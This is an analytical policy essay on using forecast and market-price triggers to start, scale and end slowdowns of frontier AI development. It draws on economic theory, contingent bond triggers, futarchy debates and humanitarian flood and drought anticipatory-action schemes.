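In 2003, a Pentagon agency planned a futures market on events such as terrorist attacks, but dropped it after a public outcry. Birchler and Facchinetti point out that even the economists who discussed the plan did not ask whether a price could both predict an attack and help to prevent it. They conclude that it could do both only under very restrictive assumptions.

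Their model also shows when a price stays informative. Suppose a supervisor always halves whatever risk it infers. Investors who think a bank has a 6% chance of failing without intervention will price its debt as if the chance were 3%. The supervisor can then double the 3% to recover the 6% and act on it. This works because riskier banks remain riskier after the supervisor has acted. If it reduced every bank's risk to the same low level, all the prices would look alike.

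When acting has a fixed cost, the same price can again mean either that the risk is fairly low or that a disaster is almost certain unless someone acts. In the model, a response of strength *a* cuts the risk from *π* to *π*/(1 + *a*). Suppose the disaster would cost 100, each unit of strength costs 10, and any response costs another 10. The authority then does best to act only when *π* is above 40%, and to reduce the risk to √(*π*/10) when it does. It would leave a 30% risk alone and cut a 90% risk to 30%, so the price would be 30 cents in both cases.

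A slowdown has large fixed costs too, since a laboratory has to interrupt training runs, explain itself to investors and admit inspectors.

### Why the parties need information of their own

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, illustrate this ambiguity with a company board. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is mediocre and will stay, or that the chief executive is bad and the board is about to find someone better. If the board already has a fair idea of which is true, it can learn the rest from the price.

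The same applies to the numerical example. The closest two risks with the same price are 20% and just over 40%, so an independent evaluator whose estimate was always within 10 points of the truth could tell which of the two a price of 20 cents reflected. Risks further apart would be easier to distinguish. Bond and colleagues prove more generally that if the authority's own information is precise enough, the right response is the only consistent outcome. If the information is somewhat less precise, too much or too little intervention can also be a consistent outcome. If it is poor, there is no consistent outcome, which they interpret as a breakdown in trading.

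So a market price is most useful to parties that already know a lot, and it cannot replace inspection of the laboratories. Ten points is also a hard standard to meet, given how wide METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was.

Bond and colleagues also consider an authority that commits to a rule based only on the price, as parties using a forecast trigger would. A suitable rule can prevent trading from breaking down, but the authority must then accept the wrong response over a range of cases. An automatic rule may still be worth having if the parties would otherwise never act.

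Relying on the price can also discourage informed traders, whose trades make it informative. In Bond and Goldstein (2011), *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, traders dislike risk. A government that uses its own information to help struggling firms makes those firms' shares less risky, so informed traders take larger positions. If it relies more on the share price instead, the shares become riskier and informed traders take smaller positions. The government can therefore do better by promising in advance to give the price less weight than it will later want to, whereas a trigger that depends on the price alone gives it all the weight.

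Theoretical results are mixed on whether an evaluator should publish its findings before people trade. Bond and Goldstein find that publishing the government's goal helps, but publishing what it knows about a firm makes traders' own information less valuable. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, finds that an authority whose actions strongly affect prices should publish what it knows, because traders are otherwise too uncertain about what it will do. A slowdown that cuts a risk from 60% to 20% has a very strong effect on prices, so Siemroth's result seems more relevant. It also favours modest responses, since prices guide policy better when the policy moves them less.

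### Bank bonds that convert at a market price

The best-studied real-world proposal for a market trigger involves contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, so that the bank no longer has to repay the debt. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, some economists wanted CoCos to convert automatically when the bank's share price fell below a set level. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) explains that market prices reflect expectations about the future, but that a price trigger may make them less informative just when a bank is in distress.

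Sundaresan and Wang showed in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that when a bond converts into shares at a set share price, several share prices can be consistent with the conversion rule, or none. For example, a bank might have 10 million shares and $50 million of these bonds, which convert if the share price is $9 or less. The number of consistent prices depends on how many new shares the bondholders get and on the combined value of the shares and bonds.

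| New shares | Combined value | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $150 million | $10.00 | $7.50 | Either |
| 2 million | $130 million | $8.00 | $10.83 | Neither |
| 5.56 million | $150 million | $10.00 | $9.64 | No conversion |
| 5.56 million | $130 million | $8.00 | $8.36 | Conversion |

With 10 million new shares, conversion hurts the existing shareholders so much that fear of conversion can cause it. With 2 million, conversion helps them and lifts the price back over the threshold, which is the same contradiction as in the disaster contract. Neither problem arises with 5.56 million, because at $9 each those shares are worth the $50 million that the bank owes. But Sundaresan and Wang point out that conversion on these terms can no longer punish managers for taking excessive risks.

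Banks later issued large amounts of CoCos, but almost always with triggers based on accounting ratios or a regulator's decision. The theoretical problems were one reason to avoid market triggers, but banks also did not want a falling share price to force them to issue more shares.

The alternative, a trigger based on an accounting ratio, can come too late, as a capability trigger can. When the Swiss authorities arranged the emergency sale of Credit Suisse in March 2023, its last reported capital ratio was about 14%, far above the level that would have triggered its bonds. Its shares had already lost most of their value over the previous year. The regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bonds on its own authority.

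Economists have also tested market triggers in laboratory experiments, with 424 undergraduates in 2010 and 2011. In one arrangement, bonds converted automatically when an asset's price crossed a threshold. In another, a regulator decided whether to convert them after seeing only the prices. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) reports that both arrangements led to inefficient outcomes and conversion errors, as the theory predicted.

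A later experiment by Davis and Prescott (2017), reported in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, found that the regulator made fewer errors than the automatic trigger when conversion hurt the existing shareholders. The automatic trigger made fewer errors when conversion helped them, including in cases where the regulator had an incentive not to convert. A slowdown trigger is more like this second situation, since the response pushes the price back across the threshold and the laboratories would rather not respond. That is modest evidence for using a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to the laboratories, though a fixed rule could still make many errors.

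### A response that grows with the price

The contradiction in the disaster example comes from switching suddenly from no response to a full one. Suppose instead that the strength of the slowdown is proportional to the price *p*, so that a price of 30 cents brings 30% of the full response. The risk is then 0.6 − 0.4*p*, and a consistent price has to satisfy

*p* = 0.6 − 0.4*p*, so *p* = 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43

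At a price of 43 cents, the laboratories carry out 43% of the full slowdown, which lowers the risk to 43%. The price then matches the risk, so nobody has a reason to trade. If a full response always cuts the risk by two-thirds, each level of underlying risk leads to a different price, so people can still infer the underlying risk from the price.

| Risk without a response | Consistent price | Risk after a full response |
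|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 cents | 10% |
| 60% | 43 cents | 20% |
| 90% | 56 cents | 30% |

A partial response, however, leaves much of the risk in place. A steeper rule would remove more. If the response began at 20 cents and reached full strength at 25, the consistent price in the 60% case would be about 24 cents, with 89% of the full slowdown. But each one-cent movement would then change the response by 20 percentage points, so laboratories would stop and restart work in response to ordinary noise. Bernanke and Woodford similarly warn that rules close to strict forecast targeting are likely to perform badly.

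It is also unclear what 43% of a slowdown would be. A cap on computing power can be adjusted smoothly, but a laboratory either admits inspectors or does not. A response in a few steps would be more practical. With four equal steps, triggered at 20, 30, 40 and 50 cents, the example still has no consistent price, but the contract's value would switch between 30 and 40 cents instead of between 20 and 60.

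### Contracts whose value doesn't depend on the response

Another solution is to base the contract on something the response cannot change. A trigger could use a precursor, an earlier event that makes the disaster more likely. For example, traders could bet on whether an evaluator's next report will find that training costs fell tenfold over the past year. A slowdown that starts today cannot change last year's costs, so the contract has the same fair value whether or not the trigger fires.

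The parties then have to decide how much the precursor matters. Suppose they think the chance of disaster without a response is 80% if training costs have fallen that fast and 30% if they have not. If the precursor has probability *q*, the chance of disaster is

0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*

A 50% chance of disaster corresponds to *q* = 40%, so the trigger would fire when the precursor contract reached 40 cents. Traders set *q* through the contract's price, but nobody in the market tests the 80% and 30% figures.

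A future precursor is less safe. If the contract is on whether costs will fall tenfold by the end of next year, a slowdown makes that less likely and the contradiction returns. Questions about the recent past avoid this but give less warning, because the progress they measure has already happened. This seems acceptable for research acceleration, since laboratories know much more about their recent progress than outsiders do.

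Birchler and Facchinetti suggest adjusting the payout instead. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if there is no disaster is worth 40 cents without a response and 80 cents with one. If the agreement halves the payout whenever the laboratories respond, the contract is worth 40 cents either way, and anyone can infer the 60% risk from its price. But the right adjustment depends on how well the response works. If slowing down cut the risk only to 40%, the contract would be worth 30 cents after a response, and traders who expected a response would price it as if the underlying risk were 70% rather than 60%.

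Bond and colleagues propose a second contract, on the response itself. A disaster contract at 20 cents could mean a 20% risk with no slowdown or a 60% risk with a certain one. A contract that pays $1 if the laboratories slow down would cost almost nothing in the first case and almost $1 in the second. If a slowdown cuts the risk by two-thirds,

risk without a response = disaster price / (1 − ⅔ × slowdown price)

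With prices of 20 cents and $1, this gives 60%. The laboratories would act on the 60%, and their action would make the 20-cent price correct. In Bond and colleagues' model, the right response is then the only consistent outcome, even if the authority has no good information of its own.

The laboratories would decide the outcome of a contract that their own staff might trade. The calculation also depends on how much the response is assumed to reduce the risk. If a slowdown only halved the risk, the same prices would imply an underlying risk of 40%, and the trigger should not fire.

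### Contracts that count only if nobody responds

The most direct approach is to ask how likely the disaster would be without a response. A conditional contract does this by settling normally if the laboratories do not respond and refunding everyone if they do. In the example, it should cost 60 cents. The draft question on training costs uses the same idea.

A strict trigger undermines these contracts. If the laboratories are certain to respond once the price reaches 50 cents, every contract bought at the moment of decision for 50 cents or more will be refunded. A campaigner who wanted a slowdown could push the price from 30 to 55 cents, set off the trigger and get all the money back. Someone who knew that 55 cents was too high would gain nothing by selling, unless they could bring the price below 50 cents before the decision.

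The price is informative only if some chance of inaction remains. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that an organisation using markets to decide on proposals should randomly reject about 5% of those it would otherwise accept. A trigger could work the same way, with a public lottery that has a 5% chance of blocking the slowdown. The contracts would then settle on what actually happened.

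But the incentives would be weak. A trader who sold at 55 cents when the contract was worth 30 would earn 25 cents only if the lottery blocked the response, so the average profit would be 1.25 cents. The cost of manipulation would fall in the same proportion, from $8,100 to about $400 in the earlier example. The exchange could multiply all gains and losses by 20 when the lottery blocked a response, but traders would need enough money to cover losses 20 times as large.

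Small pricing errors would also matter more. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows how to get a conditional probability from ordinary contracts that never need refunds. If "disaster and no response" costs 3 cents and "no response" costs 5 cents, the chance of disaster without a response is 3/5, or 60%. If the 3-cent contract rises by one cent, the estimate rises to 80%.

The bigger problem is that the lottery itself adds risk. Blocking the response raises the chance of disaster by 40 percentage points, so a 5% chance of blocking it adds two points to the overall risk. A company might accept a similar added risk to learn whether it should change its chief executive, but governments probably would not accept it for a catastrophe. If the lottery did block a slowdown, people at the laboratories might be frightened enough to slow down anyway. Lotteries make more sense for small, reversible steps,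 such as an extra round of safety testing before a release.

### Cause and correlation

The inaction also has to be random. Suppose the risk without a response is either 90% or 30%, with equal probability, and the laboratories privately know which. They slow down 90% of the time when the risk is high and 50% of the time when it is low. Most of the cases in which they do nothing are then low-risk ones, and the conditional contract is worth

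(1/6) × 0.9 + (5/6) × 0.3 = 40 cents

If nobody responded in any of the cases, the average risk would be 60%. The contract is priced correctly for what it pays, but a reader who took its price as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk by 20 percentage points.

The blogger Dynomight makes this objection to all conditional markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. (Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by such markets.) A conditional price estimates how often the disaster happens in cases where people do nothing, but a decision-maker needs to know what would happen if they chose to do nothing. The two can differ because correlation is not causation.

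Dynomight argues that putting the market in charge doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. There is a market for each, and the organiser will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B because, if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

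*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes an experiment in which Bolton Bailey tried a version of this with real traders. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, until Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the markets closed. By the close, the prices were accurate.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in such examples are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. His remedy is to announce when the decision will be made, let people with inside information trade, and use prices from just before the decision. Dynomight replies that the market's closing price is new information for anyone who traded earlier, though the resulting error may be small. In an example with a coin that has a 40% chance of heads, Dynomight guesses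 that traders would overpay by less than 10 cents.

A trigger that can fire at any time has the order of events that Hanson warns about. Suppose the risk without a response is 45% today, and next month's news will change it to either 70% or 20%, with equal probability. If it rises to 70%, the laboratories will respond and traders will get a refund. The contract will be settled only if the risk falls to 20%, so it is worth 20 cents today even though the risk is 45%.

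For decisions with no fixed date, Hanson suggests treating each possible date as a separate decision, with waiting as one of the options. The parties could check the price on the first of each month and use a new pair of contracts each time, one conditional on slowing down now and one on waiting another month. This would remove most of the bias from later news, and comparing the two prices would show how much worse the outcome was likely to be if the parties waited another month. But it would also divide already thin trading among many short-lived contracts, each of which would need its own chance that the parties would not act.

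For a catastrophe, it is probably better to ask a panel of forecasters or AI evaluators, "How likely is this if nobody responds?" They can answer without a lottery or refunds. Nobody can score their answers if the laboratories do respond, so the parties would have to judge the forecasters or evaluators by their record on other questions.

### Forecasts that make laboratories race harder

The discussion so far has assumed that the response reduces the risk. But a forecast that AI will soon take over AI research is also a sign to laboratories, investors and governments that the prize is close. If they react by racing harder, the forecast raises the risk it describes.

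Suppose the risk of disaster is 40% if the laboratories keep to their present pace and 60% if they speed up, and that they speed up whenever the price is 50 cents or more. The price can then match the risk at either 40 cents, where no laboratory speeds up, or 60 cents, where they all do. A rumour that moved the price from one to the other would change the risk to match.

Racing can also increase gradually. Let *r* be the risk if nobody reacted to the price, and let *s* be the number of points by which the risk changes for each one-point rise in the price. The consistent price is

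*p* = *r*/(1 − *s*)

In the graded slowdown above, *s* was −0.4, which lowered a risk of 60% to 43%. If racing makes *s* equal to +0.5, an underlying risk of 30% rises to 60%, and each further point of underlying risk adds two points to the price.

Traders would not necessarily correct this, since the higher price is accurate. Bond and Goldstein's model includes governments that amplify a firm's fortunes, for instance by closing weak banks instead of rescuing them. When such a government relies on prices, informed traders have more reason to trade. By analogy, a market on AI acceleration could become better at forecasting a race while making the race worse.

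Forecasts have probably helped drive an arms race before. In the late 1950s, US intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and politicians campaigned on closing the "missile gap". The US expanded its own missile programme. In September 1961, after satellite photographs were available, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. Domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services also pushed the US to build more, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts contributed.

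Nobody has measured how strongly forecasts affect the pace of AI research. Laboratories already have their own evidence that progress is speeding up, so a public forecast may not change their beliefs much. Investors and governments have less inside information and would probably react more. A forecast published without any agreed response seems the most dangerous, because it draws attention to what the winner could gain and gives nobody a reason to expect rivals to hold back.

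An agreed response creates a different incentive to race. If the threshold is 50 cents and the price has reached 45, a laboratory that expects a slowdown within months has a reason to start its largest training run immediately, just as people rush to buy before a tax rise. That rush would help push the price up faster, and laboratories would already have more powerful models when the slowdown began.

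The parties can reduce the gain from rushing by basing the limits on an earlier date. If a slowdown capped each laboratory's computing power at its level six months before the trigger fired, buying extra chips at the last minute would not raise the cap. A laboratory would still have any model it had trained during those six months, so the agreement should also stop it from using that model for AI research until the slowdown ends.

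## Setting the level, the waiting time and the response

A forecast trigger needs a threshold, a rule for how long the forecast must stay above it, and a response. The simplest way to set the threshold is to compare the cost of responding with the harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if nobody responds, *L* the loss from a disaster, *a* the share of that loss the response averts, and *C* the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile when

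*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*aL*)

If the loss is 50 times the cost and the response averts 40% of the loss, the threshold is 1/(0.4 × 50), or 5%. The formula already accounts for responses that turn out to be unnecessary, because the parties bear the cost *C* whether or not a disaster was coming.

| Loss as a multiple of cost | 10% averted | 40% averted | 80% averted |
|---|---|---|---|
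| 10 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.025% |

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes risk thresholds as a probability combined with a degree of harm. The formula also needs the cost of acting and how much acting helps, and people will disagree most about these. If a pause cost the world a year of output and a disaster cost 50 years of it, the ratio of harm to cost would be 50 and the threshold would be 5%. If the pause cost only 1% of a year's output, the ratio would be 5,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.05%. Anyone who expects AI to bring large benefits soon will put the cost of a pause much higher. The Institute for Progress counts faster growth and new cures among the benefits a slowdown could postpone.

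Abaluck writes that an extinction risk above 10% within the next year would require immediate action, but leaves the choice of threshold to a separate analysis. If a pause averted 40% of the expected loss from extinction, 10% would be the right threshold only if extinction were just 25 times as bad as the pause. That ratio is hard to defend, so 10% is better understood as a level at which almost everyone should agree to act, and a trigger set there would probably fire too late.

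### Risk over what period?

A risk threshold is hard to interpret unless it specifies the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5–10% for an AI catastrophe, and a forecasting group that in 2022 put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. These estimates would have triggered a 5% threshold on total risk years ago. But a 25% risk spread evenly to 2100 is about 0.4% a year, far below a threshold of 5% a year.

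The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each reached that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe in a year would be 30%, three times Abaluck's level. The project based the figure on what the US might achieve while staying ahead of China, and calls it enormously high in one sense. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

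The parties also have to combine the risks of different dangers into one number. Abaluck suggests that this headline number might be the largest of the separate risks. If a biological disaster and a loss of control over AI were independent and each had a 4% chance, the headline number would be 4%, below a 5% threshold, even though the chance of at least one of them happening would be nearly 8%. Multiplying each danger's probability by its loss and adding the results would fit the formula better.

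### Why low prices are hard to trust

Low thresholds make sense for catastrophes, but low market prices are unreliable. At 4% interest, a dollar due in two and a half years is worth about 91 cents today. Nobody has a reason to pay more than that for "No" on an impossible event, so "Yes" can stay at 9 cents and set off a 5% trigger. The risk of a wrong settlement also raises the price of "Yes".

For a real catastrophe, the price may be far too low instead, because money would be worth so little afterwards. Low prices are also cheap to manipulate. In the sponsored market with *b* = $100,000, a manipulator who raises the price from a correct 3% to 5% spends about $2,100 up front and loses about $490 on average.

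Surveys and panels avoid the interest problem, but their small probabilities are hard to check. Among 100 independent events, about two should happen if the true rate is 2% and about five if it is 5%, a difference that chance could easily hide.

A contract on a precursor can move the threshold into a range where forecasts are more reliable. If the risk of disaster is 21% when training costs have fallen tenfold and 1% when they have not, a 5% threshold for disaster corresponds to a 20% threshold for the fall in costs (1% + 20% × 20% = 5%).

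### One price or a week of agreement

Even when forecasts of 5% are accurate, 19 out of 20 of the disasters they warn of would not have happened if no one had responded. A waiting period can screen out only mistaken readings, such as a manipulated price or a brief reaction to a rumour, so it can't prevent these alarms.

Suppose each of three sources wrongly rises above the threshold four times a year, three times for one day and once for ten days. If the errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

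| Rule | False alarms |
|---|---|
| One source, one reading | 4 a year |
| One source, above the threshold for a week | 1 a year |
| Median of three, one reading | About 0.9 a year |
| Median of three, above the threshold for a week | About 1 in 20 years |

The last rule's apparently excellent result depends heavily on the three sources making independent errors. If one in five of the ten-day errors came from a rumour that moved all three sources, the rule would produce a false alarm about every four years. Deliberate manipulation can also last more than a week, as it did on Manifold.

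Using the median can add more delay than the one-week waiting time, because two of the three sources have to cross the trigger level. If the second source is one point behind the first, it crosses a month later when forecasts rise by one point a month, or six days later when they rise by five points a month.

The right waiting time depends on how bad the forecast is. Suppose the loss is 50 times the cost of a slowdown, and each week of delay reduces the share of the loss that a slowdown would avert by one percentage point. At a risk of 5%, waiting a week adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.01 × 50, or one-fortieth of the cost of a slowdown, while preventing one false alarm saves the whole cost. But if the risk is 50% and the share falls by ten points a week, the expected loss from waiting a week is two and a half times the cost of a slowdown. A sensible rule might therefore require the forecast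 to stay above 5% for a week or above 25% for a day.

### From first evidence to action

The waiting week is only a small part of the delay. Here is an invented but plausible timetable for a trigger that relies on quarterly reports from an evaluator:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Evidence waits for the next report | 6 weeks on average |
| The evaluator checks and publishes it | 3 weeks |
| Two of three forecasts cross the threshold | 2 weeks |
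| The median stays above the threshold | 1 week |
| The parties confirm the reading | 1 week |
| Laboratories stop their training runs | 1 week |
| **Total** | **14 weeks** |

If forecasters are slow to update their beliefs, the delay will be longer. Monthly reports would shorten it by about four weeks, compared with one week for removing the waiting period.

Gan's model helps show whether 14 weeks is too long. It covers the 18 months in which, on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75% if nobody slows down. Progress speeds up so much that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Applying a 14-week delay to Gan's equations gives these results:

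| Threshold (risk per month) | Risk crosses it | Response begins | Chance of catastrophe in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month 5.8 | Month 9.0 | 4% |
| 4.9% | Month 13.1 | Month 16.3 | 28% |

With the higher threshold, the response may come too late to be worth making. In this model, a pause stops the development of stronger AI, but the existing AI stays in use and remains dangerous. From month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes. If the laboratory moves its research computing power to safety, a pause still helps until month 16.7.

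These dates depend on untested assumptions about risk. A 14-week delay matters much more when progress is speeding up than when it is steady. Since the trigger has to work when progress is speeding up, the parties should set the threshold below the level that the cost formula gives. This is practical only if the first response imposes little burden.

### Floods and droughts

Humanitarian agencies already use forecast triggers with a cheap first response. OCHA's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) set out a plan for severe floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. (OCHA is the UN's humanitarian coordination office.) The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million, to be used in two stages:

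1. **Readiness.** A river model gives a more than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the flow at one gauge will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. CERF releases the money, but agencies can spend it only on essential preparations.
2. **Activation.** A five-day forecast puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Agencies can then spend the rest, mostly on payments of about $53 per household.

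The UN approved the plan on 26 June 2020. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the first stage began on 4 July and the second on 11 July. In *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, Hassan (2021) reports that CERF allocated the money within four hours, and that more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening.

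The designers used 55 years of river records to estimate that water reaches one metre above the danger level about once in ten years. The five-day forecast is typically off by 15 to 30 centimetres, so they lowered the threshold from 1 metre to 0.85 metres.

When Hassan applied the rules to records since 1987, the first-stage forecast set off the readiness trigger five times, but the water reached the activation level in only two of those cases. The water also reached that level three times without a readiness warning. This error rate would be too high for an expensive response, but agencies can accept it when a false alarm leads only to some preparation.

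The three-day requirement is also worth copying. It applies to the days the forecast covers, so nobody has to wait three days to check it. An AI trigger could require the risk forecasts for the next 3, 6 and 12 months to exceed their thresholds on the same day. A glitch in one forecast then wouldn't set off the trigger, but a manipulator who moved all three still could.

OCHA activated the Bangladesh plan again in July 2024, and it reached 478,140 people, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) then updated the plan's forecasting models and funding.

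Drought triggers work over months instead of days. By early June 2026, five of the eight drought plans listed by OCHA (2026) had been activated. Three of them, in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador, had released $10.5 million in March to protect up to 145,000 people, according to PreventionWeb's *El Niño 2026* (2026). Chad's plan was activated on 30 April and again on 9 May, releasing $4.4 million in total. National authorities had first confirmed the seasonal forecasts, according to Anticipation Hub's *From preparedness to activation* (2026), but this human check did not stop the money from arriving early.

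### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how strict conditions can slow a trigger down. Investors received interest but lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and the World Bank then gave that money to poor countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank support;
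- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries.

The 12-week wait for COVID-19 ended on 23 March 2020. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* reports that the first growth test failed. The next test found exponential growth from 31 March, but it needed another week of data and the result came out only in mid-April. On 27 April, about 17 weeks after the outbreak began, the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by 30 September.

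The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the scheme slow and late. Artemis, which covers this kind of insurance, replied that the bonds were meant to pay out when poor countries needed the money, and that those countries had less than 1% of the world's reported cases on 31 March. But reported cases depend on testing, and earlier payouts could have funded preparations if the rules had not limited them to countries with an outbreak.

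All the conditions had to hold at once, so the payout had to wait until the last one was met. Investors had reason to want strict conditions because a false alarm would have cost them money. Laboratories negotiating a trigger would have the same incentive. The facility also had a separate cash fund, which needed only the steering body's approval and paid out within days of getting it. The fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks.

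### What AI lacks

The pandemic bonds relied on cases and deaths that had already happened, so the flood and drought plans are closer precedents for a forecast trigger. According to CERF (2025), these plans are designed for shocks that occur roughly every three to five years. Designers can test a proposed rule against past floods, count its mistakes and adjust it after each new flood. They can't test a rule for AI taking over AI research this way, because that has never happened.

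Even for floods, the evidence is limited. Two of the five readiness warnings were correct, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%.

Floods are also easier in other ways. Engineers have measured the same river in the same place for decades, nobody gains by hiding its height, and sending money to villages doesn't change how much water arrives. A household that receives $53 before a flood that never comes can still use the money, but a laboratory can't recover the months it lost to an unnecessary pause.

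Parties to an AI trigger could make up for some of this by setting the first threshold low enough that the trigger fires once or twice a year. They would learn whether the data arrive on time, the evaluators get access and everyone keeps their promises, but not whether a forecast of catastrophe was right.

### From closer monitoring to a pause

If the response has several steps, each step should have its own threshold, based on the extra cost it adds and the extra loss it averts. The next table divides the response from the 5% example into three steps. A full pause costs 1 unit in total, and a disaster costs 50 units.

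| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring by outside evaluators | 0.01 | 2% | 1% |
| Limits on using AI for AI research | 0.24 | 16% | 3% |
| Full pause | 0.75 | 22% | 7% |

Together, the three steps cost and avert as much as the single response, but monitoring now starts at 1% and the pause only at 7%. The pause has a higher threshold because the cheaper measures have already reduced the risk. Splitting the response into steps also makes it easier to find a price consistent with the response, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

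The AI Futures Project describes several options for the more expensive steps. In one, a government stops work on stronger models by requiring laboratories to use all their computing power to serve customers. In another, it requires them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving models. Publication makes the safety rule easier to enforce, because a laboratory that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would have to share the results with its rivals.

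Another option would restrict laboratories' AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This seems best suited to an acceleration trigger, because the nine-month lag makes little difference when progress is slow and a large difference when it is fast. By contrast, fixed shares of computing power provide most of their extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

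The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, because it is the easiest measure to enforce, and then replace it with finer limits. That order makes sense if a trigger fires late, but an early warning leaves time to begin with monitoring. The Institute for Progress also proposes thresholds for automated AI research, but would respond by directing computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI or making automated research safer.

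### When to resume

Abaluck would end a pause once the forecast risk of resuming work has fallen and stayed low for a fixed period. Experts would carry out an extensive audit in the meantime. The forecast has to be about the risk *if work resumes*, since the current risk may be low only because work has stopped.

The level for resuming should be lower than the level for stopping. If both were 5%, a forecast that moved between 4.8% and 5.2% would repeatedly stop and restart the laboratories. Stopping at 5% and resuming after a month below 3% would prevent this, but some pauses would last longer than they should under the cost formula.

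*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal based on tests of dangerous capabilities, would let developers resume only after they had met certain safety thresholds. This has an advantage over relying on a forecast alone, which can fall when a laboratory hides evidence or forecasters lose interest. An agreement could reasonably let a forecast start a pause but require a demonstrated improvement in safety to end it. It would also need a review date, in case safety research makes no progress.

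It would be hard to choose the length of a pause in advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the risk of catastrophe that remains after a joint pause that everyone observes:

| Length of takeoff without a pause | Risk after a 24-month pause | Risk after a 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 36 months | 26.1% | 10.3% |

The third year of the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.4 percentage points in the faster case and 15.8 in the slower one. If a year's pause does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 50, the third year is worthwhile in both cases, because it prevents 2.2 units of expected harm in the faster case and 7.9 in the slower one.

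A restart can also be too fast. In Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. If the laboratory then devoted the usual half of that power to research, it would progress twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. It could match the pace it would have had without the pause by devoting only one-eighth. An agreement should therefore limit research computing power after the pause as well as during it.

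### Speed limits

Some economists recommend adjusting a limit continuously instead of waiting for a single alarm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that are unsure whether a technology is good or dangerous. They can learn by scaling it up, which can't be undone, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures much of the gain and bears only part of the harm.

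The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes that path the company's upper limit in each period and revises it as evidence arrives. The limit stops the company from going too fast. If the company chooses to go slower, it probably has private information that the technology is risky, and that risk should concern society even more because the company is less cautious than society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under this limit as it would if the regulator controlled the company directly. No other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn.

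They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. This is an advantage over a promise to stop everything at 5%, which a government might regret when it had to keep it. Forecasts could still help set the limit. If the forecast risk rose from 1% to 3%, for example, the regulator might cut the permitted growth in training computing power from fourfold to twofold a year.

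The proof assumes a single company and a regulator whose information the company can't corrupt. The paper also leaves open what the limit should be and how to enforce it. AI development involves competing laboratories that can hide evidence, so the result supports adjustable limits in general but not any particular number.

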